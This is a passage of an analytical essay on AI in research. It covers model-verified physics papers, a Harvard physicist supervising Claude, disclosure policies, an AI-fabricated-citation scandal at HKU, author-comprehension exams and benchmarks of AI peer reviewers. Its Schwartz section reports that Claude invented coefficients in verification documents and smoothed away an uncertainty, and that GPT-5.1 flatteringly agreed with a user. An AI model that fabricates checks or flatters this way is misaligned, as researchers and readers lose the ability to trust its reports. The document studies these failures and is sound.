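The verifier prompt covered equations and reasoning steps, so a model could answer it thoroughly without considering whether the condition measured the right thing. The referee wanted another application. Hsu knew the subject well, but he had checked the derivation, and its conclusion matched his earlier work, so he had little reason to doubt the result.

Even Oppenheim, who works in the field and had no stake in the paper, missed the problem on first reading. Commenting on his own blog post, *Theoretical Physics Slop* (2025), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit wrote that the paper is "not obviously nonsense" and that finding its flaws takes an expert some effort. He expects many more papers like it and too few experts to read them. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied that people in this field often publish papers that confuse nonlocality with nonlinearity.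 She doubts that GPT-5's work is worse than average, so the journal might well have accepted the same paper from a human author working alone.

Oppenheim also asked three leading models of the time, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to review the paper. None identified the flaw until he pointed them to it. GPT-5.1 then replied that his challenge was "exactly the right one". Models readily agree with their users, so this reply is no better evidence for Oppenheim's view than the verifiers' approval was for Hsu's. GPT-5.1 had done better in an earlier exchange, where it pointed out that the paper added nothing new. These were informal trials of models that are now a year old, so they are weak evidence of how well current AI reviewers would do.

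The paper already contained the best warning. Researchers often try a new test on cases with known answers. Weinberg's theory was one, and it passed. Hsu noticed this and looked for an explanation in microcausality. He could also have tried the test on a linear but nonlocal Hamiltonian, which takes a few lines of algebra. The Hamiltonian would have failed, which would have suggested that the test was detecting nonlocality.

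### A calculation with known checks

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a textbook on quantum field theory, had more ways to catch mistakes. In an account that Anthropic published in March 2026, he describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in his own speciality. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the project was to repair the prediction there. Schwartz chose the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself. He limited himself to text prompts and never edited the files.

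After three days, Claude had completed 65 of the 102 tasks in its plan and written a 20-page draft. Before Schwartz read the draft closely, its equations seemed right and its plots matched expectations.

| What Claude had done | What Schwartz needed to know |
|---|---|
| Left out one source of uncertainty because it looked too large, then smoothed the curve | Which sources the uncertainty band should include |
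| Copied the central formula from a different physical system | That this system needed a new calculation of one component |
| Assumed that one kind of radiation changes the C-parameter in proportion to its momentum, when the change depends on the square | That the claim needed a derivation |
| Invented coefficients in documents that were supposed to verify the paper | What the paper's own formulas contained |

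The most serious error was the wrong central formula, because all the later work depended on it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz didn't notice the error at first. He spent hours tracing the problem to the formula, then corrected it with one short prompt. He also had to tell Claude which standard checks to run, such as whether the result reduced to a simpler known one in the appropriate limit. Each check took Claude only about five minutes and exposed more mistakes.

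Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini review Claude's calculations, and GPT solved an integral that Claude couldn't. Like Hsu, he considered agreement among the models a good sign. But when he went through the work himself, he found a few places where all three had missed terms, including one left over from a standard procedure for removing infinities.

Even with close supervision, the project took only two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a graduate student. He thinks the final paper is correct and a valuable contribution to the field.

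Hsu and Schwartz were both experts, so expertise alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. Schwartz could check his answer against an established method, known limits and a computer simulation. Hsu was proposing a new criterion, so he had much less to check it against. Someone without their training would have been even worse off. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, Hsu himself warns that non-experts who use AI in frontier research, even PhD students, are likely to produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output".

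### What agreement between models is worth

The case shows that a researcher can do correct algebra on the wrong question and that several models can approve the result. Generate-and-verify did steer Hsu away from axiomatic field theory, though, and one disputed paper isn't enough to estimate how often it fails.

Approval from several AI models, like approval from several human reviewers, counts for less if they overlook the same things. Suppose half of the arguments that a researcher tests are sound, and three models all approve a sound one 80% of the time. If each model independently approves a flawed argument 30% of the time, all three will approve only 2.7% of the flawed ones (0.3³). An argument that all three approve is then about 97% likely to be sound. Now suppose that half of the flawed arguments have a flaw that none of the models checks for, so all three approve these as often as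 sound ones. The probability that an argument approved by all three is sound drops to about 66%. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 67%, because they would approve those arguments too.

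## What does "reviewed by humans" assure when the work is outside the author's field?

Publishers now routinely ask authors who used AI to include a statement like the one in Hsu's physics paper, that people checked the work and take full responsibility for it. Readers learn from this who is accountable if the paper is wrong, but they learn much less about whether anyone tested its claims, especially if an AI model contributed something none of the authors knew enough to judge.

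### What authors declare

Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, introduced a template for these statements in 2023. Authors name the AI tool and why they used it, then state that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and take full responsibility for the publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow, requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, holds authors fully responsible for a manuscript, "even those parts produced by an AI tool", according to HKU LKS Faculty of Medicine's *Guidance on the Use of Generative AI in Research Theses*.

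*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of many journals and conferences. These commonly rule out AI models as authors and make people responsible for all of the content. Some policies, such as those of NeurIPS and the medical journal JAMA, generally also require authors to verify any claims, references, code and analyses that a model generated, but authors don't have to report how they verified them.

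Suppose the theorist and the programmer behind the image-classifier paper sign Elsevier's statement. The theorist could honestly sign after spending a week re-deriving the proof or after reading it once and correcting the punctuation, since the theorist decides how much editing the text needed. A reader of the published paper can't tell who reviewed the text, which claims they looked at, what method they used, or whether they knew enough to find a mistake.

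If every author signs a "reviewed by humans" statement, it can't help readers tell careful authors from careless ones. Suppose half of all authors check their work. If all of them sign, only half of the signed papers have been checked. The statement is informative only if careless authors are less likely to sign it. If half of the careless authors refused and everyone else signed, 67% of the signed papers would have been checked. But careless authors have little reason to refuse when the wording is too vague to be proved false.

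SODA, a leading conference on algorithms, required authors to disclose their use of AI in submissions for its 2027 meeting. Kretschmer (2026), who served on the program committee, calls the policy "effectively useless" in *On AI Disclosures*. Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and only a few of the well-meaning ones gave enough detail to help a reviewer. One group of authors admitted, in reply to their reviews, that they had never read their own submission and had generated all of it with AI models to see whether it would get past the reviewers.

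The reviewers' approval also didn't necessarily mean they had read the whole paper. SODA guaranteed only that they would read the first ten pages, the abstract and the references. One paper assigned to Kretschmer got positive scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs were empty.

Kretschmer wants conferences to require detailed disclosures, and the essay opens with one. Kretschmer used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, search for legal precedents, recall forgotten words and help with the bibliography, but wrote all of the text without it. This helps a reader work out where an AI error might have entered. Authors would have to report separately what they did to check a model's contributions, in something like a claim-by-claim record of who checked what.

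### Able to check, checked and right

Payan's team use "capacity to verify" to mean the knowledge and reasoning an author needs to critically assess the claims, methods and evidence behind their own contribution. They point out that an author with this capacity may not have verified anything, and that the work may still be wrong.

The theorist in our example can check the proof, but with a deadline approaching may decide that it looks standard and leave it unchecked. A theorist who does check may still miss an error, as most of the BMJ's reviewers did. An unchecked proof may also be correct, so whether an author can check a claim, whether they did, and whether the claim is true are separate questions.

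An author who can't recognize a wrong step in an argument from an unfamiliar field can't check the argument by reading it, even if they go through every line slowly and sincerely. "Reviewed by humans" may then be true and still give a reader almost no reason to believe the argument.

Authors can still check claims outside their field. A programmer who can't follow a proof can try the theorem on small cases, and anyone can look up a reference. An author can also ask a specialist, or learn the subject, as Hsu did before dropping the models' idea about axiomatic field theory. Each of these is a test the claim could fail, but it's hard to know which tests matter. Schwartz had to tell Claude which standard checks to run on the collider calculation, and someone new to the subject wouldn't have known what to ask for.

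### A part that no author can judge

Long before AI, researchers vouched for things they didn't understand. In interviews for the greCAPTCHA study, one participant said, "We just know we have to use this statistical stuff for our results." Another had relied on a mentor for the statistics in a paper, and scored zero on a test of background concepts the paper depended on.

Relying on a co-author for work outside one's own field is often reasonable. A biologist who trusts a statistician knows something about the statistician's training and earlier work, and has probably heard them admit when they were unsure. The statistician's name is on the paper too, so they have something to lose. No single author has to understand the whole paper if each part has an author who understands it. The ICMJE's rules allow for this division of labour. Under them, authors should be able to identify which co-author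 is responsible for each part, and should have confidence in the integrity of one another's contributions.

An AI model can supply a part that has no such author. Suppose the theorist and the programmer want to add a guarantee that their classifier works equally well for photographs from different countries. A model writes four pages of argument using a branch of statistics that neither has studied. The theorist finds the notation consistent and the reasoning easy to follow. The programmer runs the accompanying code, which prints sensible numbers. Each is slightly reassured that the other hasn't objected. Both can truthfully declare that they reviewed the guarantee, yet neither could have spotted a false assumption in it. If a reader later asks about that assumption, they can only pass the question to the model.

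An author can reasonably trust a model as a biologist trusts a statistician, provided there are grounds for confidence in the model on that particular kind of task. Models are now better than many specialists at some kinds of work, and it may be wiser to trust a model's integral than a tired colleague's. But grounds for confidence are hardest to get outside one's own field, because an author who can't tell a good answer from a bad one can't learn from experience how often the model is right. A biologist can rely on what other statisticians think of the colleague. An author could similarly test the model on published problems with known answers, or pay a statistician for an afternoon. Even with excellent grounds for trust, "we relied on the model for this guarantee" would be more useful to readers than "we reviewed it".

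### The Hong Kong fertility paper

In *Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong* (2025), Yiming Bai, a PhD student at the University of Hong Kong (HKU), and five co-authors asked why the city's birth rate had collapsed. They used census data to divide the fall between 1981 and 2021 into three components: fewer women marrying, married women having fewer children, and unmarried women having fewer. They attributed 69% of the fall to the decline in marriage.

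At least 20 of the paper's 61 references appear not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation* put the number at up to 24. Paul Yip, the professor who oversaw the work as corresponding author, said that Bai used AI to help with the references and did not verify them. Yip learned this only after people raised the problem online.

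One of the invented papers listed Yip as an author. Yip, a professor of population health, could have checked at least that reference without a database, because he knew whether he had written it. Either he didn't look at the list or he looked without noticing. He hasn't said publicly which parts of the analysis he checked.

The other authors included an employee of the government's statistics department and academics in statistics, health sciences and mathematics. Yip said they had given advice and helped with the data analysis. Nobody except Bai seems to have been responsible for the references, although this sounds like a normal way to share out the work. Two rounds of peer review didn't expose the problems with them either. The journal accepted the paper on 11 September, a day after the final revision.

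Yip argued that there had been no breach of academic integrity because the paper's content wasn't fabricated. The publisher similarly stated in its first notice, a day after his apology, that the conclusions, data and theoretical framework were unaffected. This is plausible for the 69% figure, which comes from census data and wouldn't change if a false citation about women's role in the family were removed.

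But the paper's own numbers were a reason to look more closely. One table puts the birth rate in 1996 at 1.19 children per woman, and another puts it at 0.93. The abstract describes a rebound that lasted until 2015 and a sharp decline after 2016, but the second table shows the rate falling from 1.21 in 2011 to 0.88 in 2016. The same table gives a 1981 rate of 1.93 for all women and 1.47 for married women. If both totals cover the same ages, unmarried women must have had more children than married women at some ages, which would be very surprising in Hong Kong in 1981. These may be copying mistakes or the result of an unusual definition, and the 69% may still be right. To find out, somebody would have to redo the calculation from the census data, and a single day left little time for that.

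HKU's investigation confirmed that some of the cited publications were AI-generated and did not exist, and that Bai hadn't disclosed the use of AI, according to RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025). The journal retracted the paper in December at Yip's request. Yip stepped down as associate dean and left two research committees, and Bai became subject to the university's disciplinary procedures. *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the publisher acknowledged in its retraction note that the editorial office had overlooked verifying the references. Yip and Bai both faced serious consequences because they were answerable for the paper, but being answerable hadn't led either to look up the references beforehand.

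### Ten authors asked to explain their papers

An editor who wants to know whether authors understand their work can ask them. Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, tried this during two weeks on duty in August 2026, according to a 机器之心 report based on Shah's account. Shah informally picked ten papers heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk before any decision on whether to send the papers to reviewers. One author withdrew the paper, another was too busy, and a third made an appointment but didn't turn up.

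That left seven papers. Their authors ranged from undergraduates to university teachers and independent researchers, and most had written alone. Shah asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then harder ones about particular formulas, theorems and experimental choices.

One author answered every question. Three could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. The other three, all sole authors, couldn't answer the basic questions. Two of them seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third couldn't find where the paper supported several key results in its abstract. Two of these three later emailed answers, which the detector Pangram scored as 100% AI-generated. In another meeting, an author explaining the paper's analysis inadvertently described p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a statistically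 significant result).

The author who answered every question had made a major error in one of the paper's main claims. Shah found it while reading the paper, and the author accepted that it was an error. TMLR rejected the paper but allowed the author to resubmit after correcting the mistake or narrowing the claim, an option it did not offer for the other nine. The interview identified someone who could understand and repair the work, but finding the error took a separate reading of the paper.

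The trial doesn't show how common these failures are at TMLR, because Shah chose the papers informally from the group that editors had already judged weakest. Even if he had drawn the seven at random from that group, three failures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 10% and 82%. Sole authors, who have no colleague to leave the difficult parts to, were also overrepresented. An author may do badly in a conversation with a senior editor because of nerves or weak English, but neither explains very well why someone can't find their own main result.

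The trial does show that some people submit papers they can't explain. Shah concludes that a publication is poorer evidence of a researcher's ability if authors can't explain or defend their papers. Shah also concludes that some of these people may go on to judge other people's work, since many journals and conferences recruit reviewers from among their authors.

Shah spent 20 to 25 hours preparing for and holding the meetings about eight papers, with an AI model's help in understanding them. Doing the same for nearly 800 submissions a month would take at least 2,000 hours, which is a full month's work for a dozen or more people.

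### An exam on one's own paper

Shah also helped develop greCAPTCHA, which automates this kind of questioning. The name combines the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam, with the CAPTCHA tests websites use to block bots. An author uploads a paper and a description of their contribution. An AI model writes questions about that contribution, the author answers under supervision, and software grades the answers.

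For the trial, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two questions of each of four types. The examples here are for our image-classifier paper.

| Type of question | What the author must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Pick the version of a fact that matches the paper (multiple choice) | Which of these four gains in accuracy did the paper report? |
| Unstated rationale | Explain a choice that the paper doesn't justify | Why did you compare the method with older classifiers of the same size? |
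| Background knowledge | Explain a concept that the paper takes for granted | What does it mean for a classifier to be stable, and why does your theorem need it? |
| Failure mode | Describe a realistic case in which the method or result would break down | On what kind of photographs would the gain disappear, and why? |

The team recruited 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, mostly PhD students. Each answered eight questions on one of their own papers and eight on an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before, with up to 15 minutes for each set. They averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones.

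The team measured how well the scores separated the two groups using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the tests on people's own papers is higher than a randomly chosen score from the tests on unfamiliar papers, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the exam was no better than chance, and 1 would mean every own-paper score was higher than every unfamiliar-paper score. greCAPTCHA's AUC was 0.90, so the own-paper score was higher in roughly 865 of the 961 possible pairs.

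The multiple-choice questions contributed almost nothing (AUC 0.595) because participants could search the paper for the answers. Leaving them out raised the overall AUC to 0.934. Participants thought the questions about rationales and failure modes tested understanding best.

Even with an AUC of 0.90, the exam makes many mistakes once an editor sets a pass mark. The team report a false-positive rate of about 20% at best, so roughly one in five people would fail on a paper they had written. The share of accusations that are false depends on who takes the exam. Suppose, for illustration, that it also catches 90% of authors who don't understand their papers. If 100 out of 1,000 authors don't understand their papers, the exam flags 90 of them along with 180 of the 900 who do, so two thirds of the accusations are false. If editors test only suspicious papers and half of those authors don't understand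 them, about 18% of the accusations are false.

TMLR plans to use the exam in this second way. From January 2027, some authors will have to take a greCAPTCHA interview before their submissions can go to full review, according to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). The exam's designers advise against treating a failure as proof that an author broke the rules, and many participants wanted human oversight of the decisions and a way to contest a grade. Those safeguards will be important if a low score can stop a paper from reaching reviewers.

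### What the exam can and can't measure

The study compared people's own papers with papers they had barely seen, but journals need to distinguish authors who can check their AI-assisted work from authors who can't. The study recruited no one known to be in the second group. A careless author who knew an exam was coming could also study for it, whereas the participants didn't know exactly what the session was for.

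The evidence on whether preparation helps is mixed. One participant had asked an AI model to explain the whole unfamiliar paper, yet scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper. Another prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper close to their research area, compared with 53.1 on their own paper. Preparation isn't necessarily cheating, because an author who has to study a paper thoroughly to pass might find its mistakes.

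People who knew the unfamiliar paper's field didn't score significantly higher than those who didn't, which the team take as a sign that greCAPTCHA measures more than general expertise. This is weak evidence, because it compares only 16 people with 15 others, and the specialists did score somewhat better, most clearly on background knowledge. The team argue that the sample was large enough because it revealed a gap between people's scores on their own papers and on unfamiliar ones. But that gap was probably much larger than the one between specialists and non-specialists, and the team measured it by comparing each person's own scores, which makes a difference easier to detect.

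Participants complained most about the grading. Twenty-three weren't sure how much detail to give, and 16 disagreed with some of the marks. One got a low score for explaining something they had devised and protested, "I made this up myself". Participants mentioned time pressure in 20 interviews and typing in 12. Three people worried that the exam would disadvantage people with disabilities or those who read and write English slowly. Three junior researchers scored lower on their own papers than on the unfamiliar ones. The team think these scores probably reflect real gaps in the researchers' knowledge, but warn against punishing junior authors too harshly. Even so, 23 of the 31 participants were strongly positive about the experience overall.

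When co-authors divide the work, an author may get questions that only a co-author can answer. This happened to three participants, one of whom remarked, "I should go ask my co-author why he did it this way". The team suggests letting authors excuse themselves from a limited number of questions with "I didn't work on this part". This would be fairer to each author, but it could let all of them avoid questions about the part that an AI model supplied. The image-classifier paper's two authors could each pass the questions about their own contributions and excuse themselves from those about the statistical guarantee. An editor would have to compare their answers to notice that neither claimed to have worked on it.

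Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the paper is right. Payan's team note that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate evidence, and questions about methods can't confirm that the data are real.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has chosen a simpler requirement for its 2027 meeting. Every submission needs a video in which one of the authors explains the work. The program committee says it is concerned that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A video takes the organizers little effort, and authors may be reluctant to appear on camera explaining something they don't understand. But they can rehearse it, read from a script that a model wrote, and skip whatever they find difficult, and nobody interrupts to ask where the paper proves its main claim. In Shah's trial, two of the three authors who couldn't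 answer basic questions face to face sent written answers afterwards, which suggests how much live questioning matters.

### Penalties for work that nobody checked

arXiv relies on punishment. Its one-year ban for incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output applies to every author of the paper, including those who never used the model. Afterwards, arXiv will post their new papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Under this rule, the programmer could lose access to arXiv because of a reference that the theorist never looked up. That is harsh, especially on junior co-authors, but it gives everyone who signs a reason to spend an hour on the checks that need no special knowledge.

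Some authors don't check their papers for placeholder results before releasing them. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and more than a dozen arXiv papers that contain unfinished results or notes that the numbers aren't real. The abstract of one arXiv paper reports success rates of 100% and 90.6% on sets of proofs, but the figures come from a table captioned as a planning scenario, "not measured results". Another has notes beside its main results about replacing the numbers with real runs later.

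At least five of the arXiv papers date from June 2026 or later, after the announcement of the ban. Shah cautions that the notes don't establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone intended to mislead. A few of the cases are minor, such as a caption that explains an abbreviation the paper never uses. But for the paper with the 100% success rate, every co-author approved an abstract that the paper itself contradicts, and noticing this would have taken no expertise.

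A penalty like this can only discourage carelessness that leaves visible traces. An author can avoid the penalty by running the experiments, or by deleting the notes and keeping the invented numbers. Deleting the notes is much quicker, and it would remove the only warning a reader had. The ban also gives authors little extra reason to worry about a false assumption in an unfamiliar field, because even an expert who found one could rarely prove that nobody had checked it.

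Human review can exempt AI-generated text from a labeling requirement in the EU's AI Act. Article 50(4) requires organizations and professionals to label AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has been through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the Act's timetable, both the duty and the exemption have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's late-2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act would not have delayed this duty.

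The rule is meant to tell readers where a text came from, so it would be unfair to judge it as a test of accuracy. It probably doesn't cover a specialist paper on image classifiers, but it could well cover a university's public summary of a drug trial. Suppose a model writes that summary and a press officer with no medical training reads and approves it for the university's website. If that reading counts as human review, the university can leave off the label, even if the summary overstates what the drug does.

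## Can AI reviewers find the errors that people miss?

An author who can't judge part of a paper, or an editor who can't find a qualified reviewer, can have an AI model review it. This takes minutes and often costs less than a dollar. In tests from 2026, the best AI reviewers found more than 60% of the errors researchers had planted in papers. Human reviewers in the medical experiments found a quarter to a third. But models also report errors that aren't there, and different models tend to misjudge the same papers.

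### Reviews that editors preferred

King and Worthington compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. They used 124 drafts that university faculty had sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write long, constructive reviews before a paper goes to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated their reviews as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each draft, following the same instructions as the experts.

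*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that another model, GPT-5.5, compared the reviews without knowing which was which and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI had written any of the reviews, chose the AI one in 26 of 30 judgements. False statements about the drafts were roughly three times as common in the human reviews, and the AI reviews cited no invented sources. Their advantage remained when King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, which suggests that the AI judge was not simply favouring AI prose.

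These measures show how good a review seems and how often it is wrong, but not how many of a paper's errors it catches, because the drafts were real and nobody had a list of their errors. A review can be accurate and helpful and still miss the flaw that invalidates the paper. The reviewers' task in rapidPeer is to help authors revise, not to decide whether a paper meets a journal's standard. Turner therefore thinks AI can do the part of reviewing that improves papers, but wants an accountable editor to decide what to publish.

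King and Worthington cite two other recent comparisons, with conflicting results. Across 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

### Counterexamples in mathematics

In mathematics, a model can sometimes prove that it has found an error. If a theorem states that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*, a model can give the counterexample *n* = 40, which produces 1,681, or 41 × 41. Readers can check this arithmetic themselves without having to trust the model.

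A team at MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, used this approach on arXiv papers. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for counterexamples, and the team had each one verified and graded by severity. *AI reviews are the new normal*, a post by one of the team, gives the results:

| Most serious problem found | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
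|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| The statement has a gap if read literally, but its intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error, so a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The 1.5% is only two of 137 papers, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 5%. Still, the fall probably isn't due to chance. At the earlier rate, we would expect about eight major errors in that many papers, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be about 1%.

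The post offers two explanations. Papers may be getting better because authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds, which matches what the post's author hears from colleagues. Or GPT-6.1 Sol may be missing more errors because it has more trouble finding them in arguments that an AI model helped to write, and more than a quarter of arXiv papers began to acknowledge AI use in those two months. Specialists could help settle the matter by closely reading a sample of the later papers. If they found major errors in papers that GPT-6.1 Sol had passed, the second explanation would look more likely.

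Searching for counterexamples also cannot expose a wrong published proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample exists. Failing to find a counterexample does not prove a theorem, either.

### Planted errors

Three studies have repeated the planted-error experiment with AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into 10 psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting important sentences. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into 30 new preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. They also built one of the systems they tested, Skepthical, which divides a review among several models, runs code to check numbers and reads the papers a manuscript cites. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) tested the system that reviewed submissions to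 the AAAI conference, using 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's meeting.

| Test | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | GPT-5.5, 71% | Claude Opus 4.8, 52%; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 42%; Reviewer3 (a commercial tool), 30% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical, 71% | GPT-5.5, 61%; Claude Opus 4.7, 53%; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 37% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5, 81% | Skepthical, 77%; Claude Opus 4.7, 72%; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 51% |
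| Biswas and colleagues, AI papers | AAAI's system, 64% | a model with a single prompt, 43% |

No human reviewers read the same altered papers, so we can't say exactly how much better the models are. Some of the planted errors, such as percentages that add up to more than 100, are the kind that software is good at finding. But the best systems in Zubeldia's test also found 57% to 73% of the errors the team classed as subtle. The models in the table are several months old, and newer ones may well find more.

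The number of errors an AI reviewer finds depends almost as much on its instructions as on the model. The figures for single models in Zubeldia's test come from a prompt of nearly a thousand lines. When the team asked for a referee report in one sentence, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, found 29% with the short prompt and 61% with the long one. It wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers when given the long prompt, but only read them and replied when given the short one. An author who pastes in a manuscript and types "please review this" may learn of fewer than half the errors the same model could find.

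Letting an AI reviewer use a tool also doesn't ensure that it will. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers that the manuscripts cited, but it never did. Skepthical, which is required to read them, caught 47% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models' training had covered more of that literature.

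### Errors that AI reviewers miss

Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's 100 errors, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of pre-registration (a public record of the planned analysis) and a statement that the authors had reported all of their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the best. No model flagged the omission. In the image-classifier paper, the equivalent would be a missing sentence about how the authors kept the test photographs separate from the training set, which a reviewer would notice only if they knew to expect it.

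Planted-error tests also favour clear-cut errors. Zubeldia's team deliberately excluded missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of interpretation, since these often have no agreed answer. Models may be worse at finding such problems. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) found that automatic reviewers failed to detect faulty reasoning in research papers, although they first released the work in August 2025 and so tested older models. The models that reviewed Hsu's physics paper checked its algebra but missed that its criterion might test for the wrong property. Liu and colleagues report that, in a study called BadScientist, AI reviewers of the time accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%.

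These results can all be true because the tasks, fields and models differed. Claude Opus 4.8 beat well-paid experts at writing useful reviews in King and Worthington's comparison, but it missed 48 of Litvak's 100 errors when the task was to find particular faults, some of which consisted of missing text. With the same long prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the false citations in machine learning and 18% in astrophysics. With the one-sentence prompt, it found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models seem to do best when they can test a claim by working out a counterexample or redoing a sum, and worse when they would have to judge whether an experiment was the right one to run.

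### The cost of false alarms

Doctors judge a diagnostic test by two numbers that also apply to reviewers. Sensitivity, or the detection rate, is the share of real problems that the test detects. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly identifies as healthy. A reviewer who rejected every paper would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

GPT-5.5 found 146 of the 180 errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in machine-learning papers, a sensitivity of 81%. It also raised 69 objections to unaltered copies of the same 15 papers, and AI judges rated nine of them clearly false. The team's 13% false-positive rate is the share of objections that were false. We can't calculate specificity, the share of papers that received no false objection, without knowing how the nine were distributed. It would be 40% if they fell in nine different papers and 93% if they all fell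 in one.

Most of the other 60 objections were about real or at least debatable problems in papers that nobody had tampered with. Nearly every paper has something wrong with it, so a model that recommended revision whenever it found a fault would recommend it almost every time. That wouldn't help an editor tell which papers have a serious error.

Suppose an AI reviewer gives that verdict with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and an expert needs two hours to check each alarm. If *e* is the share of papers with a serious error, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then the share of alarms that are real is

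*es* / (*es* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*)).

For 1,000 papers, with invented values:

| Papers with a serious error | Specificity | Errors found | False alarms | Expert hours | Hours per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 210 | 70 | 560 | 2.7 |
| 6% | 90% | 42 | 94 | 272 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 90% | 7 | 99 | 212 | 30 |
| 1% | 99% | 7 | 10 | 34 | 4.9 |

The AI reviewer is equally good in the first three rows, but finding each error takes eleven times as much expert time when only 1% of papers have one. At that rate, reducing false alarms is the better first step. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would only cut the time per error from 30 hours to about 22, whereas raising the specificity to 99% would cut it to less than five.

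False alarms about mathematics are especially troublesome because it takes skill to dismiss them. In Zubeldia's test, the judges rejected 30% of the leading systems' mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their general comments.

Real AI reviews also contain many comments instead of one verdict. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's papers, or about 51 per paper, to find its 71 errors. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were right. An editor who spent two minutes considering each comment would need about an hour and 40 minutes per paper, nearly as long as the BMJ's reviewers spent on a whole review.

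A tool can make fewer comments, but it then risks leaving out important ones. In its developers' own comparison on 78 papers, *CMU Paper Reviewer* averaged 4.7 comments per paper, of which 4.5 (95.5%) held up. Stanford's Agentic Reviewer averaged 11.1, of which 6.6 (59.8%) held up, and OpenAIReview averaged 18.6, of which 10.7 (57.6%) held up. The CMU tool therefore made fewer bad comments, 0.2 per paper against 4.5 and 7.9, but also fewer good ones. Such results depend heavily on the standard of judging. In Zubeldia's astrophysics test, fewer than 9% of the Stanford tool's objections were clearly false.

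Ideally, a model would find every problem and report only the ones that matter. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (Parsa and Rezaei, 2026) tested this approach on ICLR submissions. A pool of 256 AI-generated concerns covered 79% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, weighted by seriousness. The best 32 concerns would have covered the same 79%, but automatic selection from the paper alone reached only 40% to 44%.

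### Does a model give the same score twice?

Some AI reviewers also score papers, and their scores for the same paper can change from one run to the next. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that researchers at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent, giving the same score in all ten reviews for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for only about a third. But for more than 90% of papers, each model's scores stayed within one point.

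Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test, because a model that gave its usual score 95% of the time would pass it for only 60% of papers (0.95¹⁰). Human decisions vary too. *APRES* (2026) reports that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on 25.9% of them in 2014 and 23% in 2021. It also found that committees of AI reviewers were more consistent.

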